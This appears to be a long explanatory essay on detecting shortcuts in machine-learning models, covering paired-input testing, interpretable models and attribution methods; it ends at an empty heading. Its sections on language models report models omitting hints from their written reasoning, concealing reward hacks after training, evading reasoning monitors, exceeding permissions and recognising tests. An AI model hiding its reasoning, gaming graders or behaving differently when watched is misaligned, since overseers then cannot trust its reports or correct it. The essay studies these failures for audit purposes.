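The auditor sees only the probabilities. They take an X-ray with no tag and no signs of disease, and the classifier returns 12%. They paste a tag into the corner, changing nothing else, and the classifier returns 73%, so the tag caused the increase of 61 percentage points. When they instead edit the lung in the original image to look cloudy, the probability rises to only 27%. The tag therefore has a much larger effect on this patient's result than the cloudy lung does.

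A single pair can mislead. Suppose another patient has a cloudy lung and other strong signs of disease worth 7 points, so that s is 6 without the tag. The probability is then 99.8%, and adding the tag raises it by only about 0.2 points, even though the tag adds the same 3 to s as before. An auditor who happened to choose this image would conclude that the tag hardly matters. Auditors therefore repeat the comparison on many images and average the differences:

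average effect = (1/n) · Σ [f(xᵢ with tag) − f(xᵢ without tag)]

They should also look at how the differences vary, since a feature may raise the score for some patients and lower it for others.

The edit itself can affect the network's output, because a pasted tag may cover part of the shoulder or have unnaturally sharp edges that were absent from the training images. The auditor can check for this by pasting a plain patch of the same size in the same place. Similarly, DeGrave's team compared the effect of swapping markers with that of swapping random patches.

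A pair of images also tests only the feature that the auditor changed between them. In real data, a hospital's tag appears alongside that hospital's scanner, way of storing images and mix of patients. If the classifier recognises the hospital by faint traces of the scanner, adding a tag will not change its prediction, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that it does not use the hospital as a shortcut.

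The method also works for text. Zhong's team applied it by keeping a task fixed and changing only the user's identity. A pair of prompts can differ in a name, a dialect, or the order of the answer options. Swapping words is easier than making sure only one thing has changed, because a different name may also suggest a different age, country and social class.

### Letting another model write the tests

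The most common objection to behavioural testing is that testers must think of a shortcut before they can test for it. A partial answer is to have a second model produce the test inputs. An image generator can edit X-rays, as RoentMod does when it adds signs of disease to healthy scans. A language model can write hundreds of prompts that vary in subject, tone and supposed user, then follow up on any odd replies with more prompts. Such prompting tools have done well in blind audits of language models with implanted behaviours.

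Varying many features at once makes such testing surprisingly efficient. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 X-rays and decides by coin toss whether each of 30 properties is present, such as a tag, a chest tube, a dark border or a tilted patient. For any one property, about 500 images have it and 500 do not. The other properties are balanced between these two halves, apart from chance, so the difference in average score estimates the effect of that property. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is

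0.3 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.019

If a property raises the score by 0.06 on average, its estimated effect would be about three standard errors above zero. The auditor can estimate all 30 effects from the same 1,000 images, instead of making a new set for each.

This can even catch some shortcuts that depend on a combination of features. If the tag adds 0.4 to the score only when two other properties are also present, its average effect is 0.4 × ½ × ½ = 0.1, which is easy to see. If the effect requires four other properties, the average falls to 0.025, and the auditor will probably miss it in the noise.

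A generator can create test images that an auditor would not think of, but it can vary only what it is able to produce, so it will miss some shortcuts. If it never draws a metal tag, the auditor will learn nothing about tags, however many images it makes. A generator trained on the two hospitals' X-rays might also add a tag whenever it draws a diseased lung. The test images would then contain the same false correlation as the training data.

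### What a language model writes about its reasons

An X-ray classifier returns only a number, but a language model can also give reasons for its answer, and many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning first. This text might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought to test, but it may also leave out whatever decided the answer, as a loan officer's stated reasons sometimes do. Because the text is itself an output of the network, auditors should treat it as behaviour and check it against the model's other behaviour.

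Pairs of prompts make this possible. Researchers ask a question once in a plain form and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer much more often than chance would explain, the hint influenced it. They then read the reasoning and calculate:

admission rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint)

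In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early study of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was "A". In another, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned the cues and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

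Those models are long obsolete and predate training that rewards extended reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, repeated the exercise with models trained that way. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the influence in both models. A hint that appears in the reasoning is a valuable lead, but the absence of one is weak evidence that no hint played a part.

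Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn credit from the automatic grader without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

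Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, a reader of the reasoning would have missed about 11 of every 100 hacks at the start and 46 of every 126 at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google studied only a small run that was not part of any model it released, so the figures do not measure how often Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

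A model may also be able to keep things out of its reasoning when asked. OpenAI found that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to do so.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural testing relies on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. Auditors have little reason to doubt this for an ordinary X-ray classifier, but a capable language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a suspiciously accessible file, and change its behaviour in response. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

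In a recent test, OpenAI gave AI agents difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time; GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a great improvement, but Apollo Research, an outside group, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. That figure comes from separate testing, so it cannot show why the model behaved well in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of evaluation awareness, as Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

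Suppose a model would exceed its permissions in 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of tests, auditors will see violations in about 5.9% of tests (0.10 × 0.59), which understates the problem but still reveals it. If it recognises every test, auditors will see no violations, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. The average recognition rate may therefore matter less than the rate on tests designed to catch the worst behaviour, which are often the most contrived.

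A model may write that a task looks like a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Auditors can check this by giving the model the same task with and without the signs of a test and comparing the results. They can also build tests from records of real use, which contain fewer artificial clues. Both methods depend on knowing which details a model treats as signs of a test, and auditors may miss some. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counts based on written reasoning may be too low.

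### Decisions that call for reasons

Even a perfectly reliable test would not satisfy someone who thinks people have a right to know why a decision went against them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended such a right in 2022, arguing that people need explanations to look after their own interests, by adapting to the rules before a decision and contesting mistakes afterwards. A lender's model might be right about 99 applicants in 100, but its accuracy would not help the hundredth show that it was wrong about them.

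European law recognises part of this claim. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For some years it was unclear how much this required, partly because the passage that expressly mentions an explanation is a non-binding recital. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the question in February 2025, when it ruled on the Austrian credit case described earlier (C-203/22).

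Defenders of behavioural testing can accept this right, and Zerilli and colleagues do. They think a suitable explanation often doesn't need to describe the model's internals. In one of their examples, an insurer could tell a driver who did not qualify for its cheapest rate that they would have qualified if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. The insurer can find this threshold with a paired-input test, by changing one entry and running the model again. The Court likewise suggested in its judgment that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result.

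*Justifiability and AI* goes further and asks whether people need to know what produced the decision at all. It relies on a distinction between motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A bank might justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's low income, whatever the model did with that information.

The difference between the two kinds of reason is crucial for shortcuts, though. The applicant's income may be low enough to justify a refusal even if the model refused because of the postcode. The model may then refuse the next person from that postcode who earns plenty. Changing the postcode and rerunning the model would reveal this. But the bank decides which changes to try and which results to report, while the applicant usually sees only the result of one application.

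## The view that black boxes should be replaced by readable models

If a bank granted loans by a short, published list of rules, applicants could see whether their postcode counted. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that models with serious effects on people's lives should generally be this readable. She objects both to black boxes and to the usual attempts to explain them afterwards.

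### Why not just explain the black box?

In the attempts Rudin has in mind, a developer trains a second, simpler model to imitate the black box and offers it as the explanation. The argument against this runs as follows:

1. If the simpler model always agreed with the black box, nobody would need the black box.
2. If it sometimes disagrees, it misdescribes the black box in those cases, so people cannot trust it.
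3. For many high-stakes problems where the data comes in tables, a readable model is about as accurate as a black box.
4. Developers should therefore use a readable model to make the decisions.

If the simpler model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it gives a different output in one case in ten, and a person looking at a single case cannot tell whether it is one of those. Even near-perfect agreement may not help, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. In the earlier example, a metal tag matches the diagnosis in 99.9% of X-rays. A simple model that diagnoses perfectly from the lung would agree 99.9% of the time with a classifier that uses the tag, but it would be a completely wrong explanation of that classifier.

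Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But an imitation can depend on race even if the original does not, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data.

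The argument for replacing black boxes with readable models is strongest against explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. It doesn't undermine a narrow finding from a paired-input test, such as evidence that adding a tag raises the score.

Rudin supports the claim about accuracy with several cases. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while interpreting the results and then correcting the data brought larger gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations, but readable models performed just as well and an additive model won a prize. Rudin took part in both. These comparisons are several years old, and the claim covers only data whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or income.

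### Rules, points and curves

The simplest readable model is a rule list. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from records in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
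- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Its error rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. That comparison is a stronger argument against secrecy than against complexity, though, since Rudin believes COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. But a longer questionnaire is more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

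CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can eliminate most of them without testing each one, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system adds up points instead. Rudin's example predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for being 18 to 24, takes one away for being 40 or older, and adds up to three for earlier arrests. The total corresponds to a risk:

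| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with no earlier arrests scores 1, for a risk of 50%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores −1, for a risk of 11.9%. Anyone can see how much of the difference is due to age, and can object to it.

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. For a probability p, such as the chance of dying from pneumonia, it has the form

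log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline and each f is a curve that training fits to one feature. The curve for age, for example, may be flat up to 50 and then climb. Since the model only adds the curves together, an auditor can see everything a feature contributes by looking at its curve. Some versions also include terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which developers can draw as heat maps.

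A pneumonia model of this kind has a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If every other term is zero, the total is −0.85, and the risk is 1 / (1 + e^0.85), or 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age term is −0.27 and the risk is 19%.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

That model belongs to the best-known case for readable models, which began in the mid-1990s. Researchers in a large American project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

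The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home without that care.

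The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have repaired this fault, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for instance, the networks might rate them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression, where it could change the weight for asthma directly.

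In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained an additive model with one curve for each feature and terms for 10 pairs of features. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods that combine many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched them.

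The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph that showed asthma lowering the risk score. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a later talk, the old networks had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but the rule-learning program had not produced a rule that revealed it.

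An expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the term was −0.3. The 86-year-old with a fever would then have a predicted risk of 24% with asthma and 30% without. Setting the term to zero gives 30% in both cases and leaves every other curve unchanged. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less safe, because features correlated with asthma could take over part of its effect.

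The asthma rule is a shortcut in the sense used here. It passes the held-out test because the held-out patients received the same intensive care, but it fails once the model's predictions change who gets that care. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that whether the rule is a problem also depends on how the model is used. An insurer that only wants to predict deaths under existing care could use the model without repairing it.

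Behavioural testers must usually suspect a feature before they can test it. Here the auditors only had to look through 56 graphs and notice which ones contradicted medical knowledge. That still takes an expert, and they would not have noticed a shortcut whose effect matched medical expectations.

### The Rashomon set

A skeptic might think that pneumonia was a lucky case. Rudin's reason for expecting accurate readable models elsewhere is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose loss, a measure of error, is close to the lowest achievable:

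R(ε) = { f : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε }

The tolerance ε typically corresponds to a 1–3% drop in accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025).

Readable models are a tiny minority of all possible models, so if only a few models fit the data well, probably none of them is readable. When many varied models fit well, at least one is much more likely to be readable. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes assumptions under which researchers can prove that a simple, accurate model exists before they look for one.

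*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that noisy outcomes favour simple models. Nobody can predict reoffending very precisely, because much of it depends on events after the prediction. If the best models are right about 70% of the time, a test on 2,000 people measures accuracy with a standard error of about one percentage point, so a complicated model's small advantage may be due to chance. This argument for simple models is much weaker for tasks like recognising a cow, where the right answer is almost always clear and a good network is almost always right.

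A large Rashomon set makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory still to be confirmed. The set also doesn't show which features are intended. In the example of the two hospitals, the tag gave the right diagnosis in 95% of images and the lung in 85%, so a model that uses only the lung falls outside the set at any usual tolerance. A search for a short, accurate rule would return "if there is a tag, predict pneumonia". The auditor would see the shortcut immediately, but removing it would lower accuracy on the hospitals' own test by ten percentage points.

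Where good alternatives exist, the developer's choice among them matters. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model drawn at random from the set of alternatives may discriminate significantly more than the fairest one in it. Better search methods let experts compare the candidates. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds almost all the near-best small decision trees for a dataset, using far less time and memory than earlier methods.

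### Readable models for images

An X-ray has no columns labelled "age" or "asthma", and a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin nevertheless thinks that developers can build some readability into image models. One attempt, which Rudin helped to develop, is the prototype network. During training it picks out small parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. It then scores a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble them:

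score for a species = Σ (weight of prototype k) × (similarity of the best-matching part to prototype k)

Rudin reports that these prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they come from. An auditor who looked through the prototypes for pneumonia and found a metal tag among them would have found the shortcut. But unreadable network layers still compute the similarity between an image and a prototype. The network may match two patches because both show a cloudy lung or because both have grain from the same scanner, and the pictures would look the same to the auditor either way. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heat maps, which show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it.

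Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, explain their predictions in words instead of pictures. One network estimates named concepts, such as "cloudy lung" or "fluid around the lung", from an X-ray. A second, often simple, model makes the diagnosis from these estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. Developers need extra labels to train these models, since someone must mark the concepts in the training images.

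The bottleneck can leak, as Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. The estimates are usually decimals rather than yes-or-no answers, and they can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first network gives "cloudy lung" a value of 0.90 when there is no tag and 0.92 when there is one. If the second model uses a threshold of 0.91, its diagnosis depends on the tag, but the auditor sees only a diagnosis based on a cloudy lung. Training both parts together encourages such leaks whenever the listed concepts omit anything that helps predict the label.

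Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 closes this channel, but it can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. It also doesn't remove shortcuts from the first network, which is unreadable and may have learned to label a lung cloudy based on a tag.

### Language models with most weights at zero

The most ambitious attempt at a readable model for text removes most of the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron had only a few connections, instead of the thousands in an ordinary "dense" network, so a person had some chance of following them.

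The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another indicates whether they are single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing only this circuit made the model perform far worse on the task.

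Another circuit contained a shortcut. The model had to decide whether a list in the code needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and took a high average to mean two, rather than working out how deeply the list was nested. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and that a stray bracket in a comment would raise it. Both tricks fooled the model, and long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability. An auditor would hope to make this kind of discovery, but the model was tiny and the researchers spent roughly a day on each circuit.

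Sparsity severely limits capability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve on both counts, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Even in small sparse models, large parts of the computation remain unexplained, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

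A year later, the size limit had hardly changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still describes such models as hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), published a month earlier, uses five-layer models trained on a collection of simple stories.

The small circuits may also be misleading. A replication on simple English sentences, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The task was to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another test, the full model usually chose the right pronoun even when both people in the sentence had the same gender, while many of the extracted circuits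 almost always chose the wrong one. So a circuit can imitate a model on the chosen examples without describing how it works, which is the same objection Rudin makes to explanations. The replication attributes this to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, far more than in dense models.

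### Proxies, long models and chatbots

A readable model shows which inputs it uses but not what they stand for. In the pneumonia model, a missing result for one blood test lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The model was using the doctors' judgement, though no input recorded it, and its predictions could go wrong if the hospital began testing everyone. In the Florida rule list, earlier offences may partly reflect where the police patrol. Rudin replies that bias is much easier to detect and debate in a readable model. This seems right, since the auditor at least knows which inputs to ask about, but the answers have to come from people who know how the data were produced. For example, Caruana and colleagues could see that the risk of death jumped at ages 67 and 86, but could not say whether retirement, changes in treatment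 or chance was responsible.

Length is a more practical problem. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best unreadable method (an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784), but it had 4,456 terms. They say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, and that software can list those in order of importance. This helps a doctor with a single patient more than it helps an auditor, who wants to know what the model does for everyone. Reading all the terms at one minute per graph would take about 74 hours, which is tedious but possible. A shortcut that training had spread over 30 related features would be harder to spot, because each feature's curve would be almost too flat to notice.

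General-purpose language models are the hardest to replace, because no readable model can do what they do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to build readability into such models during training, but the results with sparse weights suggest that this can take a lot of compute. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make sellers report how well readable models perform. Neither rule would stop anyone from offering a chatbot, but both could matter when a company uses one for a narrow job. For example, if a lender asks a chatbot to rank loan applicants by income, debts and repayment history, a readable model may well perform just as well, because the data is a table of meaningful columns.

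## The view that predictions can be explained by attributing them to features

An additive model is readable because its output is a sum with one term for each feature. Feature attribution tries to write a single prediction of a black box in the same form:

f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is a starting value, and every other φ is one feature's contribution to the prediction. In an X-ray the features are pixels or patches, and colouring them by their φ values produces a heat map. If the corner with the metal tag is brighter on the map than the lungs, an auditor has good reason to suspect a shortcut.

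People who favour this approach see an advantage over behavioural tests because it scores every pixel, so the auditor doesn't have to think of the tag before looking. But when features interact, "share in the prediction" has no single meaning, and the main methods define it differently.

### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to one input value:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

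The slope for pixel i measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone with the parameters can get the slopes for all pixels at once, using the same calculation that training uses. Many people then multiply each slope by the pixel's value, as they would multiply a weight by a feature in a linear model.

Slopes are misleading where the output has levelled off. If the very sick patient from the earlier paired-input example has a tag, the tag supplies 3 points, the cloudy lung 1 and the other signs of disease 7, for a probability of 99.99%. The slope for the tag is 3·p·(1 − p), or about 0.0004, so the tag looks irrelevant even though it supplied 3 of the 11 points.

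Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a simpler case in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes on the way to the input instead of taking only the last one. The starting point is a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image:

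IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program brightens the black image in small steps until it becomes the X-ray, recording each pixel's slope at every step. It then multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's total change to get its score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so users can check whether they took enough steps.

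For the patient above, suppose the baseline is an X-ray with no tag and no signs of disease, which the classifier scores at 12%. The method divides the rise of 88 percentage points in proportion to the points each feature added: 24 for the tag, 8 for the cloudy lung and 56 for the other signs. The tag no longer looks irrelevant, but its 24 percentage points are not the amount by which this patient's probability would fall without it, because removing the tag would barely change that probability.

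Changing the baseline changes the scores, even though the classifier stays the same. If the auditor starts from a healthy X-ray that also has a tag, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for the tag's pixels, so the tag gets no credit. The scores now explain why this patient ranks above a healthy patient with a tag, rather than above one without a tag. For the same reason, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so if one hospital's scanner leaves a black border and the classifier relies on it, the border will not show up on the heat map.

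Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. A black image and an image of random noise can both meet this description, so the advice doesn't determine which one to use. Some researchers instead average the scores over many baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that these averaged scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output for those baselines. The path from baseline to input is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path.

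### LIME

An auditor with only black-box access cannot compute gradients directly, but can still use LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with some of the patches blanked out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

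The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many patches. The weights in g become the scores.

Rudin objects to imitating black boxes, but this imitation only has to match the model's outputs near one input. The explanation depends on how near the user decides it must match and on which copies the program happens to draw. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

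*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier, built from 500 decision trees, that distinguished online discussion group messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. Removing words and observing how its predicted probabilities changed revealed that it relied on a quirk of the dataset, including header words such as "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also found that LIME helped people without machine learning expertise pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world, and greatly improve a poor one by choosing which words it should use.

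### Shapley values on the X-ray classifier

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. If v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known, feature i gets

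φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This is the same as revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all possible orders.

Suppose an X-ray classifier gives a probability of 0.10 with neither a tag nor a sign of disease in the lung, 0.90 with the tag alone, 0.50 with the lung sign alone, and 0.95 with both. This patient has both, and there are two possible orders:

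| Order | Tag's contribution | Lung sign's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag first | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Lung sign first | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.625 | 0.225 |

The two values sum to 0.85, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.95. An auditor would conclude that the tag accounts for almost three-quarters of the rise and that the classifier has a serious shortcut.

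That conclusion is correct, but removing this patient's tag would lower the probability by 0.45, not by the tag's Shapley value of 0.625. Shapley values also don't show how the features combine. Another classifier might start at 0.10 and add 0.625 for a tag and 0.225 for a lung sign. It would produce the same Shapley values for this patient, but would give a patient with the lung sign and no tag a probability of 0.325, compared with 0.50 from the original. A hospital that treats everyone above 0.40 would treat that second patient if it used the original classifier, but not if it used the other one.

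Nor do the numbers show that relying on the tag is wrong, since the arithmetic would be identical if the "tag" were a tumour.

The hardest choice is how to handle the features treated as unknown. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) by averaging the model's output over the values these features tend to have given the known ones, but they often simplify this by treating the features as independent. The definition and the simplification can give different results for a shortcut. Suppose a classifier ignores the lung and outputs 0.9 for X-rays with a tag and 0.1 for those without. Half of all X-rays have a tag, but 80% of those with a cloudy lung do. For an X-ray with both, the simplification attributes 0.40 to the tag and zero to the lung. Under the original definition, a cloudy lung raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.74 because it makes a tag more likely. This definition therefore attributes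 0.12 to the lung and 0.28 to the tag, even though the classifier ignores the lung.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that its scores meet these conditions. Fitting a straight-line model to the four probabilities above, with equal weights, gives the same 0.625 and 0.225 but a starting value of 0.1875, so the total is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style fit produce Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

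Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

Mathematical conditions don't settle which method is right, either, because an auditor still has to decide which conditions matter. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline for both is 0, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it alone limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to meet a natural set of conditions, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations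 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) offers four other sets of conditions that do single it out.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes the score back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

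Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the score of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is usually the activation of neuron i times the weight connecting it to j. If a neuron has a score of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs get scores of 0.6 and 0.2. In this basic form, the pixel scores add up to the output.

LRP requires white-box access, and its results depend on how the network does its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that produce identical outputs for every input, but LRP gave different scores for them. The rule also has several versions, which treat negative contributions and very small totals differently.

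*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares LRP with plain gradients on a network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradients were strongest around it, in the places where the ball would have to be to change the network's output most.

### Concepts and training examples

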